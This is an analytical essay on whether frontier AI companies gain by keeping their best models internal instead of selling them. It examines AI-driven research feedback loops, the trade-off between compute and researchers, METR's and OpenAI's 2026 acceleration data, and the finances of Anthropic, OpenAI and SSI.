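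The law can also make it easier to keep a model than to sell it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before they release a frontier model to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that companies may be able to treat a system they use every day as "research" that is exempt from their obligations. A company might then delay a release just to avoid paperwork, and gain a research advantage as a side effect.

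*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, criticises safety delays for this effect. Its author accepts that releasing a model helps other companies with their research and shrinks the leader's lead, and calls this possibly the biggest drawback of a release. But the author thinks a wide gap between internal and public models is worse, because it concentrates power and leaves everyone else unprepared for what is coming. Once an AI can do most AI research, the author wants companies to release it before using it for that research themselves. This would rule out the second-best strategy, which depends on using a system before anyone else can.

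Some people at the two companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use, according to Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said only that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

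Under one version of this policy, companies would give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics or office work. Rivals could no longer ask the best model whatever they liked, so they would find it harder to copy the model or use it for their own research. But companies would have to work out what each industry needs, whereas today millions of customers find uses for a general model that its developers never thought of.

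## Whether the feedback can run inside one project

A company that keeps its best model for its own research gains most if the model can keep speeding up that research without outside ideas or new chips. Hanson and Christiano doubted that a project could do this for long, while Yudkowsky thought AI would bring nearly the whole process inside one project. Economists have since tried to estimate how strong this feedback is. In November 2026, METR and OpenAI published measurements of how fast two leading companies are improving their models.

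### Three loops and the firms they need

Better AI can lead to better software, better chips or more chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill compare these feedback loops by how long each round takes and whose work it requires. A project can use most software improvements after training a new model, which takes about three months, and can add some to an existing model sooner. A better chip design takes longer to help, because factories must first adapt to it and then make enough chips to matter.

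| Loop | Delay in each round | Who has to take part | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months | AI developers | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | Chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers | 65% |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | The same firms, plus mining, construction and robotics | 80% |

The last column gives the authors' rough odds that a loop would make progress accelerate by itself once AI did all the work, leaving aside regulation and war. They give 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and 90% for all three.

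They expect AI to take over software research first, because an AI company can watch its own researchers at work and generate the data it needs to train their replacements. Chip engineers work for other firms, often learn their craft from a senior colleague, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots.

If better software were enough for an intelligence explosion, whoever owned the best algorithms and a large stock of chips could start one without anyone else's help. This would probably happen first in the United States and concentrate power strongly. An explosion that also needed better chips would give some power to firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed far more chips would spread power across heavy industry, and might favour China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly.

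So an isolated project keeps the fastest feedback loop, but that loop is also the least likely to accelerate. The 50% figure comes partly from an estimate that doubling the research effort produces about 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and its copies never duplicate one another's work, a value of 1.2 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 11% less time than the last. A value of 3.6 means about 40% less time, while 0.4 means nearly three times as long, so progress soon almost stops.

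Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also describe a case in between, where better software makes the project's chips about a thousand times as effective and then progress slows. The project might be far ahead by then and still have to go back to its suppliers.

### Chips from other companies

The leading AI projects rely on other firms for their chips. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the circuits. A project that stops trading keeps the chips it has, but its rivals can keep buying new ones.

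Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and that better algorithms make each chip about three times as effective each year. The effective computing power of a rival that keeps up with both trends therefore grows roughly tenfold a year. To match that with a fixed stock of chips, an isolated project would need its software to improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which means about twice as many doublings. The extra software improvement needed to make up for the missing chip growth is a factor of only 1.35 after three months of isolation, but 11 after two years.

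AI can help design chips, but by 2025 the known results were fairly small. Google had used AI to arrange the components of several generations of its AI chips, though some specialists disputed how much better the layouts were. Its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a later chip. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve also found software changes that cut the time Google needed to train a language model by 1%.

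A project that designs its own chips needs Nvidia less, but it still needs TSMC to make them and ASML to equip TSMC. It also has to show TSMC its design. If Nvidia or TSMC uses AI to produce a better chip, it can sell that chip to every AI company. The whole field then speeds up and nobody gains a lead, unless one customer buys up the supply.

### Can researchers replace compute?

How much a project on a fixed stock of chips can gain from extra AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

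F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. The table uses equal weights and shows what happens if a project gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more compute.

| σ | Research effort grows |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | Not at all |

The top and bottom rows are close to the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu got from the same companies. For each company in each year, they recorded staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training, which gave them 27 observations. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers. If a company minimises its costs, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ%. On that assumption, they estimated σ at 2.58, so researchers can replace compute quite easily.

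They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A new idea may work in a small model and fail in a large one, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the best current models, and those tests become more expensive as the models grow. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

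The two answers conflict because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If a unit of compute falls to a tenth of its old price but the best models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. They were switching to the cheaper input if they need compute itself, but if they need full-sized experiments, they were spending more because experiments had become more expensive and they couldn't do without them.

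Better data might settle the matter, but Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, a report that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and they admit that it could make their second result badly wrong. The estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute that year implies a ratio of research to training 27 times as high, though the two figures may define research differently.

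Researchers might get around the bottleneck by predicting how a full-sized model will behave from tests a thousandth of the size. They could then run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test. An AI that was unusually good at such predictions would be very useful to a project that couldn't buy more chips.

OpenAI's use of its own compute is some evidence that AI labour is valuable even when chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company presumably had other uses for those chips. But it didn't give the starting share, which may have been tiny, and AI coders also help to run experiments more efficiently.

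The value of σ affects which project leads as well as how fast they all progress. If σ is near zero, the project with the most chips has a large advantage, and one that gives up buying them will struggle however clever its AI is. A project with better AI researchers can make up for having fewer chips if σ is well above 1.

### How strong the software loop is

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for σ. They ask instead how much each improvement in AI raises the research effort that goes into the next one. Progress accelerates by itself if

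(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better software on AI) > 1

They use 1 for the return to research, because software quality and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

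The paper estimates how close the companies are by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Later, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the loop a strength of just under 0.6. According to the paper, the staff probably overestimated the benefit, but the effect of each point will probably grow.

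The calculation is very sensitive to the return to research. The highest estimate cited is that software improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. Two of the researchers wrote in a note for METR that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The estimate of software progress covers the whole field, which creates a further problem for an isolated project. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic for ordinary companies, a project that produces half the progress it uses would start with a feedback loop of strength 0.3 rather than 0.6.

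Even strong feedback may speed up progress only briefly. Suppose that training a model involves two steps of 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as fast. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and speeding up the fast step further can save at most another half hour. A project that trades with others might get a better version of the slow step from one of them, whereas an isolated project has to find its own.

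Some software improvements may also do little good without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and software quality, A. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing. Some evidence supports a milder version of this effect. Gundlach and colleagues, whom they cite, found that training methods improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones.

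This would disadvantage a project with a fixed stock of chips, but it may be partly because developers expected to have more chips every year and so had little reason to search for methods that suit a fixed number. An isolated project would have a strong reason to search for them.

An AI that gets better at AI research may not get better at everything else. Computers can check code and mathematics quickly, so progress in those fields may accelerate while progress in politics, business or warfare does not. A project might then have by far the world's best AI researcher without having much more power than its rivals.

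### When projects feed one another

Instead of one loop for a company or a whole economy, Burtsev uses a separate loop for each project and adds the gains that pass between them. The strength of a single project's loop is

R = aχ/h

where *a* is how much better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this that gets through testing, approval and training into the next model, and *h* is how quickly further progress becomes harder. When R is above 1, a small gain in one cycle leads to a larger gain in the next. If *a* is 3, χ is 0.5 and *h* is 2, R is 0.75. If the project then learns to check and adopt its AI's work more quickly, so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2. It has crossed the threshold without any cleverer AI.

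For several projects, the test depends on what each receives from the others as well as on its own loop. Suppose a gain at the leading project produces 0.9 of the same gain there in the next cycle and 0.5 at its rival. A gain at the rival produces 0.6 there and 0.2 at the leader. Neither can keep the feedback going alone. Burtsev's test for a group uses matrix algebra, but with two projects, each with a loop below 1, it comes down to whether

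(leader to rival) × (rival to leader) > (1 − leader's own loop) × (1 − rival's own loop)

The left side is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the leader and the rival together amplify their gains, eventually by 10% a cycle. If the leader hides its methods and the rival gets only 0.05 from each of the leader's gains, the left side falls to 0.01 and the gains shrink by about 7% a cycle. The table shows the effects of a single improvement of size 1 by the leader.

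| Cycle | Leader, if it shares | Rival, if leader shares | Leader, if it hides its methods | Rival, if leader hides its methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

By the tenth cycle, the leader has gained about four times as much from sharing as it would have from secrecy, but the rival has gained just as much as the leader. If the leader's own loop rose from 0.9 to above 1, secrecy would still slow the leader down, but its gains would keep growing without the rival.

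Crossing the threshold doesn't make progress fast straight away, because each cycle takes time. With R at 1.1, the extra gains take at least seven cycles to double. That is nearly two years if each cycle lasts three months, and more than seven years if it lasts a year. The need for short cycles favours work inside one project, because a rival needs extra time to understand and reproduce someone else's improvement. Burtsev assumes a delay of 0.3 years for closed laboratories and one year for competing blocs of countries.

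In Burtsev's simulation of such blocs, competition raises research effort by 20% and some ideas still pass between them. The first bloc reaches general human-level AI after nine years, sooner than the open network of organisations does, but takes 13.4 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 12.6 for the open network. These dates, too, are only illustrative.

The two 2026 models differ on whether a lack of money could stop the acceleration. In Burtsev's basic model, more money speeds up every cycle but leaves R unchanged, whereas Cunningham and colleagues include the loop from revenue to research in the feedback.

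### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, studying internal data and interviewing researchers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, they concluded that the company's pace of improvement on clearly specified tasks had roughly doubled, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

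METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for 80% of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that speed by about 1.7.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, partly because one person's speed is different from a company's. If AI makes just over half of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes only twice as fast.

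People are also still part of the feedback loop. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit. Anthropic also removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

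A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research inside the company, but it doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R stays below 1 throughout, yet AI's help still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. A better test would be whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did.

It also doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Suppose Anthropic and a typical rival were level in October 2025, and then improved at 1.9 and 1.4 times the old rate, respectively. After a year, Anthropic would be ahead by half a year of progress at the old rate, and the rival would need about four months to reach the level Anthropic had at that point.

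But the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may not be real. METR suggested that the tests might have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's figure also includes models it hasn't released. METR didn't inspect other companies' private models for this assessment, and private models at OpenAI or Google might change those companies' figures too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

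Much of the earlier acceleration was shared across the field. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research organisation Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined. The most likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several competing companies now build reasoning models.

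### OpenAI's falling prediction error

In pretraining, before a language model learns to hold a conversation or use tools, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models predict a part of its own code that it kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

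Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to the middle of that range would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

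AI feedback may explain only a small part of the acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. The acceleration also looks larger because the period before it was slow. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. During those years, OpenAI got most of its progress from later stages of training and from reasoning.

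A more specific explanation, from a LessWrong user in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had trouble training larger models for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of chips ready. The user doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation. This explanation fits OpenAI's own account better than a sudden takeoff does.

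If that explanation is right, a project can build up a lead in ideas for years without much visible effect, then turn it into a better model within months. Rivals who judged it by its public models would get little warning. But those rivals might have a similar store of unused ideas, and we can't tell from OpenAI's figures whether they do.

The figures also can't show how far ahead OpenAI is, because other companies use different training data and divide text into different tokens. A model that has learned from OpenAI's code also has an advantage in predicting more of it. OpenAI wants developers to find a fair way to compare their pretraining so that they can agree on common limits. The same comparison would let outsiders measure one project's lead over another.

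## Whether sales finance growth faster than investors can

A chip used to answer customers' questions earns money but does no research. If a project has a fixed number of chips, it can do the most research this year by serving no customers, but then it has no income to buy more chips for next year.

### Renting out half the chips

Suppose two projects start with 100 chips each. The isolated project uses all of them for research and never buys another. The seller uses half for research and rents out the other half, and each rented chip earns enough in a year to buy one new chip. The table counts research in chip-years, the work one chip does in a year. The last column assumes that each rented chip earns enough in a year to buy three.

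| Year | Isolated project's total | Seller's research that year | Seller's total | Seller's total, three new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 75 | 125 | 175 |
| 3 | 300 | 112.5 | 237.5 | 487.5 |
| 4 | 400 | 169 | 406 | 1,269 |

The seller starts slowly. From year three it does more research each year than the isolated project, but its total doesn't catch up until year four. With three new chips per rented chip, its total is ahead in year three. In both cases, Christiano's argument that projects grow faster by trading is therefore right if the race lasts long enough, but not if it ends within two years.

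A seller can also choose how much to rent out. If it rents out a share *s* of its chips and each earns *r* new chips a year, its research in year *t* is

100 × (1 − s) × (1 + sr)^(t−1)

The first bracket is what the seller gives up now, and the second is what it gains later. When *r* is 1, a seller that rents out a quarter of its chips has done more research after four years than one that rents out half (432 chip-years against 406), but less after five (616 against 659). The longer a project expects to need its chips, the more of them it should rent out at the start.

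The seller could do even better by selling first and isolating itself later. If it rented out every chip for two years, it would have 400 chips. Using them all for research in years three and four would give it 800 chip-years of research, twice as much as the project that isolated itself from the beginning. A real company couldn't follow this plan exactly, because it needs research to have a model worth selling. But the example suggests that a project that wants to isolate itself should wait until near the end.

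Other assumptions help the isolated project. New chips may take two years to arrive instead of one, or investors may buy the isolated project 50 chips each year, as many as the seller's sales pay for in its first year. Research may also build on itself, so that a project's existing results grow by some percentage each year without further effort. The table applies each change separately to the example with one new chip per rented chip.

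| Change to the example | When the seller's total moves ahead |
|---|---|
| None | Year 4 |
| New chips take two years to arrive | Year 7 |
| Earlier results grow by 50% a year | Year 6 |
| Earlier results double every year | Never |
| Investors buy the isolated project 50 chips a year | Year 8 |

The seller never catches up in the fourth case because research results grow faster than its stock of chips. The early research that it gave up would have kept doubling. The gap does narrow in percentage terms, and after ten years the seller has about 94% of the isolated project's results. So if the software loop is strong enough, a project that sells gives up the lead, although it loses little if it is patient.

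Investors may buy chips for the seller too, and may be more willing to once they have seen its sales.

### When output pays for research

The chip example covers one company and ignores what its customers do with the AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study the whole economy. They start from the common assumption that ideas get harder to find, so a constant amount of research brings slower and slower progress. Two kinds of feedback can offset this slowdown.

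In the technological feedback loop, research in one field makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help people develop software, and it makes more automation possible. In the economic feedback loop, better technology raises output, and people can invest part of the extra output in further research. If the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas, growth becomes "explosive", meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

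According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth explodes if every dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually brings back more than a dollar of output, whether the models make products, do biomedical research or develop better AI.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Output in the model becomes infinite (a mathematical singularity) within six years. This result holds even if tasks that AI can't yet do limit growth, provided AI takes over those tasks fast enough.

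The simulation is stronger evidence for selling AI than it may seem. An isolated project could automate all of its own software research, but the 5% in other sectors requires chip designers, factories and laboratories to use AI as well. Unless the project works in all these industries itself, somebody has to sell them the AI.

Economic feedback is also much stronger for an economy than for one company. If a model helps its customers produce an extra $100 worth of goods and competition keeps its price down to $20, the developer can reinvest at most $20. The customers keep the other $80, and some of it may pay for better chips or a rival's research. Selling the model therefore helps finance growth elsewhere as well as the developer's own. An isolated project gets neither the $20 nor most of the benefits of the $80, though it could still buy the better chips with other funding.

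It is still unclear how strong the economic feedback is in practice. Cunningham and colleagues also include revenue in their model, but they leave it to future research to estimate whether their condition for acceleration holds with the economic loops included.

### How Anthropic came to live on its sales

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of what sales can pay for, and that has changed completely in two years. The table combines yearly figures from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with later figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

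| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of operating costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | 36% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | $1.26 billion | 96% |

Anthropic's net loss for those nine months looks far worse, at about $104 billion, but most of it isn't money the company spent. Investors had lent it money through convertible notes, which they can exchange for shares. These notes become more valuable when the company does, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss, as the Hindustan Times explained.

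A narrower calculation is closer to the chip example. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, for every dollar Anthropic spent running models for customers in the first half of 2025, it had about two cents left after also paying for marketing and its partners' fees. A year later, it had about $4.50 left. If buying a chip costs as much as renting one for three years, the money left from each chip serving customers could buy almost no new chips in 2025 and about one and a half a year in 2026. This calculation leaves out wages and research costs, and assumes that more chips would have earned as much as the existing ones.

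Investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's growth in 2025, and Kokotajlo was right that an AI project could live on their money for years. Without it, the company couldn't have reached the point where its customers nearly covered its costs. But it needed surprisingly little of that money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it.

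The return on compute can fall. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third. The company spent about $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). About half went on short-term deals, which cost much more than long ones. A company that suddenly needs more chips has to pay extra for them, even if its customers want to buy more.

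Long-term deals are cheaper but riskier. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. The Standard reports that about $69.8 billion of this is due in the year after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments. It is therefore relying on further growth, investors, or both.

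Anthropic turned to investors again in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public for the first time. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This was about twice its total revenue from the start of 2023 to September 2026.

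Investors can supply money faster than customers can, but how much they supply depends partly on sales. They valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion after seeing its revenue grow roughly twelvefold in a year, and they would probably have paid far less for the same models if nobody had been buying them. Customers pay most of the current bills, and investors are willing to pay much larger ones because there are so many customers.

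OpenAI depended on investors to a similar degree in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites accounts showing that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and treats them as reported but not officially filed. On those figures, customers covered about 38% of OpenAI's costs. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, so OpenAI depended on suppliers as well as investors.

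### What a seller would gain by withdrawing

Anthropic gives up less research to serve its customers than the example with half the chips suggests. In the first half of 2025, customers used at most 44% of its compute. A year later they used at most 27%, even though revenue was 14 times as high. By then, training, research and the company's own use of its models took at least 66%, and free access took most of the rest.

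If Anthropic had cut off all its users, paying and free, it could have increased its research compute by about half at most. Its total spending on compute had almost quadrupled over the previous year. At that rate, it would have gained as much research compute in less than four months while still serving them. Isolation would therefore have made sense only if those few months were likely to decide the outcome, or if selling access was helping rivals a great deal.

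Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. This delay hurts a project that starts selling only when it needs money, but it helps one that has sold for years and then withdraws from the market, because the chips it has already ordered will keep arriving.

Anthropic's cash at the end of June and its proceeds from the share sale add up to about $211 billion. By a rough calculation, this would cover its existing commitments for a little over two years if it had no income and no other spending, assuming that the payments after the first year are spread evenly. Wages and other costs would shorten the period. Unlike the isolated project in the example, an isolated Anthropic would thus have a growing stock of chips for perhaps two years, but it would then have to find new money or break its contracts.

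Anthropic could leave some contracts more easily than others. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch note that all or part of its deal with SpaceX could end at 90 days' notice from 2027, whereas its $110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036. Most of the long contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the chips, so the contracts that let a seller grow quickly also give it a strong reason to keep selling.

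Sales are not entirely secure either. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can reduce their spending at any time. Some revenue may come from competitors distilling its models, although the company hasn't said how much.

### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest current example of an AI company that operates without sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 to make what The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* calls a "straight-shot" sprint towards safe superintelligence. At first the company said it would release no product until it reached that goal.

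SSI is also unusually secretive. In 2025 it had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning SSI on their LinkedIn profiles. Job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering the office, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Investors nevertheless raised its valuation from $5 billion in September 2024 to about $30 billion a few months later.

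In July 2026 Nvidia took a "substantial" stake in SSI without saying how much it had paid. SSI said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, put SSI's value at $32 billion and noted that it still had no product or revenue. If the plan succeeds, SSI's compute will grow much faster in percentage terms than Anthropic's spending on compute did over the previous year. So investors can at least sometimes make a project without customers grow faster than a successful seller.

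But SSI is growing from a much smaller base. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for about two months at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in a single share sale. Investors have so far put their largest sums into companies with customers. Revenue can't explain the whole gap, though, because the two companies differ in age and size as well as in what they sell.

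Whether $7 billion is enough depends on what SSI is trying to do. Sutskever thinks AI has moved from an "age of scaling", in which more data and chips were enough, to an "age of research", in which progress depends on new ideas. If the important discovery is cheap to make, SSI can make it before it needs much compute. If it then has to train a very large model, it will need the kind of money Anthropic has. SSI seems to have reached this stage, since it announced that its research was now "worth scaling".

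Globes reported in August that SSI could be about to unveil its first product. If SSI starts selling before it reaches superintelligence, even the best-known project of this kind will have changed its original plan after about two years, whereas Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run for several years on outside money.

### What investors want in return

Investors need a reason to believe that their shares will become more valuable, even if they don't need a share of this year's revenue. To give them that reason, a secretive project may have to show them some of its secrets. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after it had received "rare access" to the company's research. The two companies will also work together to improve Nvidia's chips.

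Nvidia sells chips to most leading developers and agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the November sale. Nvidia has good reasons to protect SSI's secrets, since nobody else would show it their research if it leaked them. Still, SSI now has to trust a business partner of its rivals. An isolated project that avoids customers to protect its methods may give up some of that protection to get funding.

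Investors may also want votes, but a company with strong sales can refuse to give them any. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose a majority of the board. Shareholders who dislike the company's decisions can therefore do little except sell. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the share sale that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

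Lenders are harder to persuade with promises about the distant future, because they get nothing extra if the company becomes hugely successful. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one step below investment grade and that some of its debt pays about 8.5% a year. A project with no income would presumably have to pay more, if anyone lent to it at all.

An AI company that funds its research through sales instead of investors still faces outside demands, because it has to devote staff and compute to keeping its customers. After ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, OpenAI changed from a research laboratory into a company focused on products and revenue. This reportedly left Sutskever's team with fewer resources to study the dangers of advanced AI.

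### Parent companies and suppliers

A rich parent company can fund a laboratory from its other earnings, so the laboratory doesn't need to sell anything, as was the case for DeepMind in its unprofitable years. An isolated laboratory inside such a company avoids Hanson's dilemma, but only because the company's other divisions trade with the world.

The parent company can be more patient than outside investors because it can see all the research and doesn't have to guess how well the work is going. In return, it owns the results. It may move researchers to products it needs urgently, or share the laboratory's methods with other parts of the company, where more people will know them.

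Amazon and Google have a looser arrangement with Anthropic. They own shares in it, sell it compute, resell its models and compete with it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, more than three times that total. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion and will receive about $114.5 billion for cloud computing.

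These backers hold mostly non-voting shares, so they mainly gain a large customer rather than control. A supplier can make the same kind of deal with a project that sells nothing, as Nvidia did with SSI, because the project still needs chips. But the supplier can't lend or invest on the scale of Anthropic's contracts unless it believes the project will be able to pay, and the project's own customers are the obvious reason to believe that.

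The arrangement also works badly when money is short everywhere. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might not get all the compute it had ordered if its partners couldn't borrow enough to buy the chips. A project that relies on one supplier for money and compute could lose both at once.

### States

Some state money comes with much the same conditions as private money. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, the investors included Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and the Qatar Investment Authority (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*, 2025). These funds invest a country's savings, and a stake in a successful AI company can grow those savings without giving the country an AI programme.

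A tax-funded state programme is a much better substitute for sales. It does not have to promise anyone a profit, and a large country could afford it. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes in the first year of its commitments is less than 0.25% of annual US output, which is about $30 trillion. The state could also fund several years of research without letting outsiders use the results.

A government wants control in return for funding, including over matters that an ordinary investor would leave to the company. The US government's disagreements with Anthropic over military uses of Claude and with OpenAI over the release of GPT-5.6 were both about this kind of control. A laboratory that depended on the state for all its money would find it much harder to object. It would also depend on politicians who may lose interest or be voted out before the research produces results.

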